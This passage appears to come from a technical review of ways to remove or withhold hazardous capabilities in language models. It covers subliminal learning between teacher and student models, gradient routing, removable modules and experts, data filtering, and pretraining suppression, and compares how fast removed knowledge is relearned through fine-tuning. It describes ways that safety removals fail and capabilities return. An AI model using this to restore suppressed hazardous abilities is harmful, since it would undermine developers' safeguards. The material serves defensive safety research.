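Traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. They prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. The preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

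The clearest demonstration of the effect used handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher and student that started from the same random weights. The teacher learned to classify digits, but it also had spare outputs that played no part in its training. The student learned only to match those spare outputs on images of random noise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three spare outputs were enough for the student to classify more than half of the real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

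A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let training move the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0+\Delta$. If the matrix $J$ records how the outputs on some text change with the weights, the two models' outputs on that text differ by about $J\Delta$. One training step on the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

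$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student against the direction in which the teacher changed, whatever the text is about. Because different abilities share weights, the student can pick up some of what the teacher learned on another subject. This argument does not apply when the two models start from unrelated weights.

In a later account, Lee uses this to explain why a randomly initialised student is safe, assuming that transmission fails when starting weights differ. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transmission becomes much weaker in that case but doesn't always fail. They trained small Pythia models on numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal, varying what teacher and student had in common. The last column gives the median percentage-point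 rise in the probability of naming that animal, counting only the runs that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A preference for an animal is much simpler than a capability. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested capabilities directly. They trained a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task it could not have been trained on before. The teacher needed 50,000 examples before its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. It then wrote word lists and answers to unrelated instructions, from which the researchers removed digits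 and anything connected with the task.

A second copy of the model, trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens on this text, explained 38% of the variation. That is more than the 27% a simple linear formula explains, so the student had learned part of the network's more complicated behaviour. When the student trained only on the words the teacher had written, it explained none. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

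Withholding the probabilities isn't always enough, though. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to count letters. A student that learned only from this teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student already had some of the skill before this training, which may have made it easier to strengthen.

These findings matter for UNDO because its student starts as a shrunken copy of its teacher. Distillation could pull the student's weights back towards the teacher's, including parts that support the suppressed capability. But the calculation above applies only when student and teacher differ slightly, and shrinking every weight by 60% is a large change. The traits in these experiments were also active in the teacher, whereas unlearning has suppressed the capability in UNDO's teacher. Lee and colleagues' relearning tests would have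 picked up any such effect, and at strong settings their small students relearned about as slowly as the oracle. At weaker settings, the tests can't show whether capability survived the damage or distillation restored it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all the weights, as UNDO does. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M even when they updated all the weights, so training this way doesn't guarantee that UNDO avoids the effect.

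Many task-specific students, such as NVIDIA's pruned headline sorter, start from their teacher's weights with no noise added, so they would inherit any capability that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. A randomly initialised student avoids that, but it may perform worse with the same amount of training data, as it did in Michaud and colleagues' Python comparison.

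## Training that confines or withholds the capability

The methods described so far start from a network that has already mixed the unwanted capability with everything else. A developer who controls the original training can instead confine the capability to a part of the network that is easy to cut out, or leave out the text that teaches it. The second approach is called data filtering, and if it were perfect it would produce the oracle model.

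Developers of task-specific models rarely control the original training, so most of these methods matter to them mainly as a reason to choose one general model over another. REX is the exception because it modifies an existing mixture-of-experts model. The evidence comes from general language models, small language models that researchers trained for the purpose, and one genome model. None of the studies pruned or distilled the resulting model into a task-specific one.

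### Reserving neurons for one subject

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of those changes depending on what the example is about, so that knowledge of one subject builds up in a chosen part of the network. The 2024 version blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which also disturbed the training of other weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved on it with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which blocks only the updates to the weights.

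Before training, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 neurons in every layer for the forget set. In their largest model, each layer has 4,096 such neurons. Training then follows different rules for different text:

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | updated | used, but not updated |
| Labelled as retain set | set to zero | updated |
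| Unlabelled | updated | updated |

The retain rule makes the rest of the network learn to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

A small example shows why this can work even when some of the labels are missing. Suppose that the right output on a biology text is 5, and that the network produces $r+f$, where $f$ comes from the reserved weights and $r$ from all the others. Suppose too that non-biology text alone would bring $r$ to 2. Labelled biology texts can change only $f$, which settles at 3. Setting $f$ to zero then leaves an output of 2, the same as in a model that never saw any biology. If an unlabelled biology text turns up late in training, the error is

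$$5-(r+f)=5-(2+3)=0,$$

so $r$ stays where it is. In a filtered model, which has no $f$, the same text would produce an error of 3 and push $r$ towards 5.

Real networks never fit their training text this perfectly, but Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect. They trained a network of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. This means that less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the weights that remained, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all of these are tiny by current standards.

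Shilov and colleagues then trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated what percentage less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high percentage means poor performance, which is the aim for biology but undesirable for other subjects.

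| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the same total computation on other subjects. SGTM removed the most biology, but it damaged the related subjects far more than the weak filter did. A developer who needs a medical model without a particular biological capability would have to take that damage seriously.

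Shilov and colleagues measured relearning by fine-tuning each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or SGTM.

SGTM's general loss was slightly worse than the filtered models', which alone might make it relearn more slowly. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been easy to recover. All of these results are measured in loss because the models were too small for meaningful WMDP scores.

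### Removable modules

SGTM reserves space for one forget set. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several capabilities that an operator can switch on or off separately. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each capability to every feed-forward layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

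where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, for example, the core and the virology module both run. The module always updates, while the shared weights update only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. On general text, the shared weights always update, and a random module occasionally runs too, so that the core learns to cope whether or not modules are present.

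This is less strict than SGTM because half of the labelled virology batches still change weights that stay in the model. It also makes the full model better at virology, whereas under SGTM's default settings the model is poor at biology even before anyone removes the reserved weights.

Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing its loss with an ordinary model's loss over the course of training. A score of 0.8 means that the model has the same loss as the ordinary model had 80% of the way through training. The table shows their results on children's stories, where each capability was a story topic and the models had 26 million parameters.

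| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because a model can learn most of what it needs to write a story about aliens from stories about other topics.

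In a more realistic experiment, an 800-million-parameter model learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again gave results close to those of filtering, while fine-tuning on about half a million tokens undid most of the maximum-entropy unlearning. One GRAM model can serve any of the 16 combinations of its four modules, whereas filtering needs a separate training run for each combination.

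A simpler method did about as well. The researchers trained a model on general text alone and then trained a separate LoRA correction for each of the four subjects. Leaving out a correction gives a model that was never trained on that subject. GRAM did better when several capabilities were on at once, and when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. With half the data labelled, removed capabilities scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, since both of those methods train on unlabelled virology as if it were general text.

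Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models did relatively worse on removed subjects and recovered less when fine-tuned. Part of this trend comes from the test, because the fine-tuning set stayed at half a million tokens, a smaller share of what the larger models had trained on. Roland and colleagues don't know how later instruction training would affect the separation, so anyone who turns such a model into a specialist would have no earlier results to rely on.

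### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

SGTM and GRAM shape a network as it first learns. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to achieve a similar separation in models whose training is finished. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works on mixture-of-experts models:

1. Measure how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. Then weaken the originals, by half in the biology experiment on Qwen3.5.
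2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and the router. On general text, the new experts are switched off, so the original experts have to manage without them.
3. During the same training, penalise the router if it sends hazardous text elsewhere or general text to the new experts.
4. Cut out the new experts and apply a light RMU pass to the expert layers that remain.
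5. Put the new experts back and fine-tune the whole model on instructions. Then cut them out again to make the public version.

The main routing penalty depends on $\bar z$, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{h}}\max(0,\ \tau_{\text{h}}-\bar z) & \text{on hazardous text,}\\ \lambda_{\text{s}}\max(0,\ \bar z-\tau_{\text{s}}) & \text{on general text.}\end{cases}$$

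For Qwen3.5, $\tau_{\text{h}}$ was 0.75 and $\tau_{\text{s}}$ was 0.02, so the penalty disappeared once the new experts had at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and no more than 2% on general text. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the new experts weren't trained and stayed as they were copied, so training on the hazardous text changed only the router.

The table follows that run, on a model with 35 billion parameters. The figures are percentages, and the last four rows are comparisons.

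| Stage | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts added and trained | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| New experts cut out | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Light RMU pass | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| New experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| New experts cut out again (public version) | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| *Cut and cleaned model, fine-tuned directly* | 63.0 | 79.4 |
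| *Same RMU pass on the original model* | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| *Best rival method (RMU), before fine-tuning* | 44.1 | 82.4 |
| *Best rival method (RMU), after fine-tuning* | 78.3 | 82.0 |

Cutting out the new experts removes something specific to them. In a similar model, Intern-S2, removing them lowered biology accuracy to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it almost unchanged, at 78.9%. But the cut alone leaves much of the biology capability in place. On Qwen3.5, it lowered biology accuracy by about 20 points from the original, and the RMU pass lowered it by another 30.

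Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in the experts, because putting them back raises accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the RMU pass disturbs only a few early layers, and the returned experts might give hazardous text a route around the disturbance, so that later layers can use knowledge that was there all along. Both explanations could be partly true, and this experiment can't separate them.

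### Was the public version fine-tuned?

In the main comparison, REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8% during fine-tuning, while the best rival rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The order of the steps matters because the researchers fine-tuned the REX model with its hazardous experts in place, so those experts could absorb changes related to biology, and removed them afterwards. They didn't fine-tune the public version again, although people who download open models often do.

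Jin and colleagues did run a close substitute, in which they fine-tuned the model directly on the same 250 million tokens after the first cut and the RMU pass. Biology accuracy rose to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before the RMU pass. Intern-S2 also returned to its earlier level, scoring 64.3% before RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid the RMU pass and left the effect of the cut in place. Gemma 4, the third model, recovered less, scoring 70.2% before RMU and 55.7% after fine-tuning.

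For a company that downloads the public version and trains it for a job, 63% is therefore a better guide than 42.8%. It is still 15 points below what RMU alone retained after the same fine-tuning. A company that performs REX itself can fine-tune for the job first and cut the experts out last, the order that produced the 42.8% figure, but it would have to repeat the process for later updates.

None of this was a relearning test in the usual sense, because nobody fine-tuned the models on hazardous text. The fine-tuning text consisted of instructions from which the researchers had removed life-science material. Results were better for cybersecurity, where the public Qwen3.5 model scored 27.3%, close to guessing, and the directly fine-tuned one scored 35.9%.

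The general scores also obscure a familiar pattern of greater damage in related subjects. After the cut and the RMU pass, Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on the ten MMLU subjects closest to biology and health, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% on the others.

### Leaving the data out

Filtering the training data leaves no unwanted capability to remove later, provided the filter finds the right documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter starts with a list of terms drawn from WMDP's biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of those terms and sends the rest to a small classifier, which determines whether each one is about the hazardous subject. The first step takes little computation and clears more than 90% of the documents, and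 the whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

A stronger version skips the classifier and discards every document the word list catches, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. Neither version noticeably reduced unrelated abilities.

To test how long the effect lasted, they fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, more than ten times as long as models treated with the best post-training methods. Resistance can still allow some learning, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partially with enough data. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so filtering had less knowledge to withhold than it would in a strong current model.

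For task-specific models, the most important result is that filtering withstands harmless fine-tuning. About 12,000 steps of training on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The same training quickly removed the effect of circuit breaking, the approach behind representation rerouting. Filtering is much safer in this respect than RMU, which a few examples can undo.

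Circuit breaking lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions more than filtering did, but filtering worked better when the model had to judge each answer without lettered options. Filtered models could also use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, as it might if they had a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the combinations worked when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned a model and put the information in its prompt.

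A model may also learn part of a withheld subject from related data. The developers of Evo 2, a domain-specific model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning brought out some of the missing ability in some cases. Linear probes also detected some of it in the model's internal states without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues describe the ability as modest and say it doesn't amount to a real-world threat.

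Since Evo 2 never saw those viruses, the probes can't have found memorized information about them. The model must have learned something from other genomes that carries over, and the probes' own training supplied the rest. Filtering removes only what the model can't learn from the remaining data, and in a domain as tightly connected as genetics, that may be much less than the developer hopes.

### Pushing back during pretraining

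If the remaining data can still teach some of the unwanted subject, a developer might use the discarded documents to train against it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this idea in *DETER*, with a method of the same name and medicine as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical 20% of a large web corpus and pretrained on the rest. Every 50 steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. In the main experiments, this step used three or five times the current learning rate.

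Gradient ascent usually ruins a model that has already been trained, but here it did better than six gentler losses, including maximum entropy. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that suppression and ordinary pretraining complement each other, because suppression opposes medical predictions while pretraining keeps supporting useful ones.

They measured relearning by fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counting the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's PubMed loss. The table shows results for their largest models (1.03 billion parameters). Each loss is the difference from the unfiltered model's loss, and "token filtering" means hiding individual medical words instead of removing documents.

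| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to medical answers, but the model caught up about 14 times faster than the one with suppression.

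Another of their experiments showed an even larger mismatch between early damage and lasting effect. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and in the main experiments pretraining and suppression each had their own. When the two shared one set in a 113-million-parameter model, the PubMed loss before fine-tuning rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the model took no longer to catch up. It had also become far worse at biology, which it was supposed to keep.

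Suppression's advantage over plain filtering grew with model size. Undoing it took 3 times as many tokens as undoing filtering in the smallest models and 20 times as many in the largest. Every method still failed within the tests. Suppression was undone with 2.09 million tokens, 0.010% of the amount used in pretraining, and anyone with the weights could do that much training. On medical questions, token filtering had caught up with suppression by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning, so the twentyfold advantage applies to PubMed loss and not to medical ability in general.

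### Why the token counts don't match

These studies seem to contradict each other. Filtering withstands 300 million tokens in one, but fails after 85 to 92 million in another and after only 0.10 million in a third.

| Study | Model size | What counts as recovery | Filtering | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology | 85–92 million | 13 million |
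| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | 0.10 million | 0.15 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | None set; tracks WMDP accuracy | still resisting at 300 million | not tested |

The biggest difference is in what the models had to match. The Wikipedia models had to match a model that had already trained on Wikipedia biology, in the same style as the test. The medical models had pretrained on web pages and had to match another web-trained model on PubMed papers, a kind of writing fairly new to both. A little fine-tuning teaches a model how medical papers are written, which lowers its loss even if it learns hardly any medicine. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a short novel, can't replace the medical fifth of a web corpus, so much of the medical models' quick recovery probably came from learning the style.

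WMDP is a different kind of test, because a model has to know particular facts to answer correctly. The researchers also stopped at 300 million, before the models had failed.

The training runs differed too. Shilov and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of other text, which they left out of the token count. Each of their steps used 0.26 million biology tokens, so a model that needed only 0.10 million would have finished during the first step. Glarou and Jaggi looked for the learning rate that would undo the removal fastest in each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate.

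The RMU figures from the two studies are also not directly comparable. RMU looks much weaker than filtering in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia study and slightly stronger in Glarou and Jaggi's medical study, but Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data. Their figure of 0.15 million tokens therefore measures what RMU adds to filtering, whereas Shilov and colleagues' 13 million measures its effect on a model that had learned the biology.

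Comparisons within each study are fairer because the models share their data, size and test. In these comparisons, SGTM lasts about as long as filtering and far longer than RMU, and suppression during pretraining lasts longer than filtering alone. It is still unknown how SGTM would compare with DETER, and Glarou and Jaggi leave that experiment to future work.
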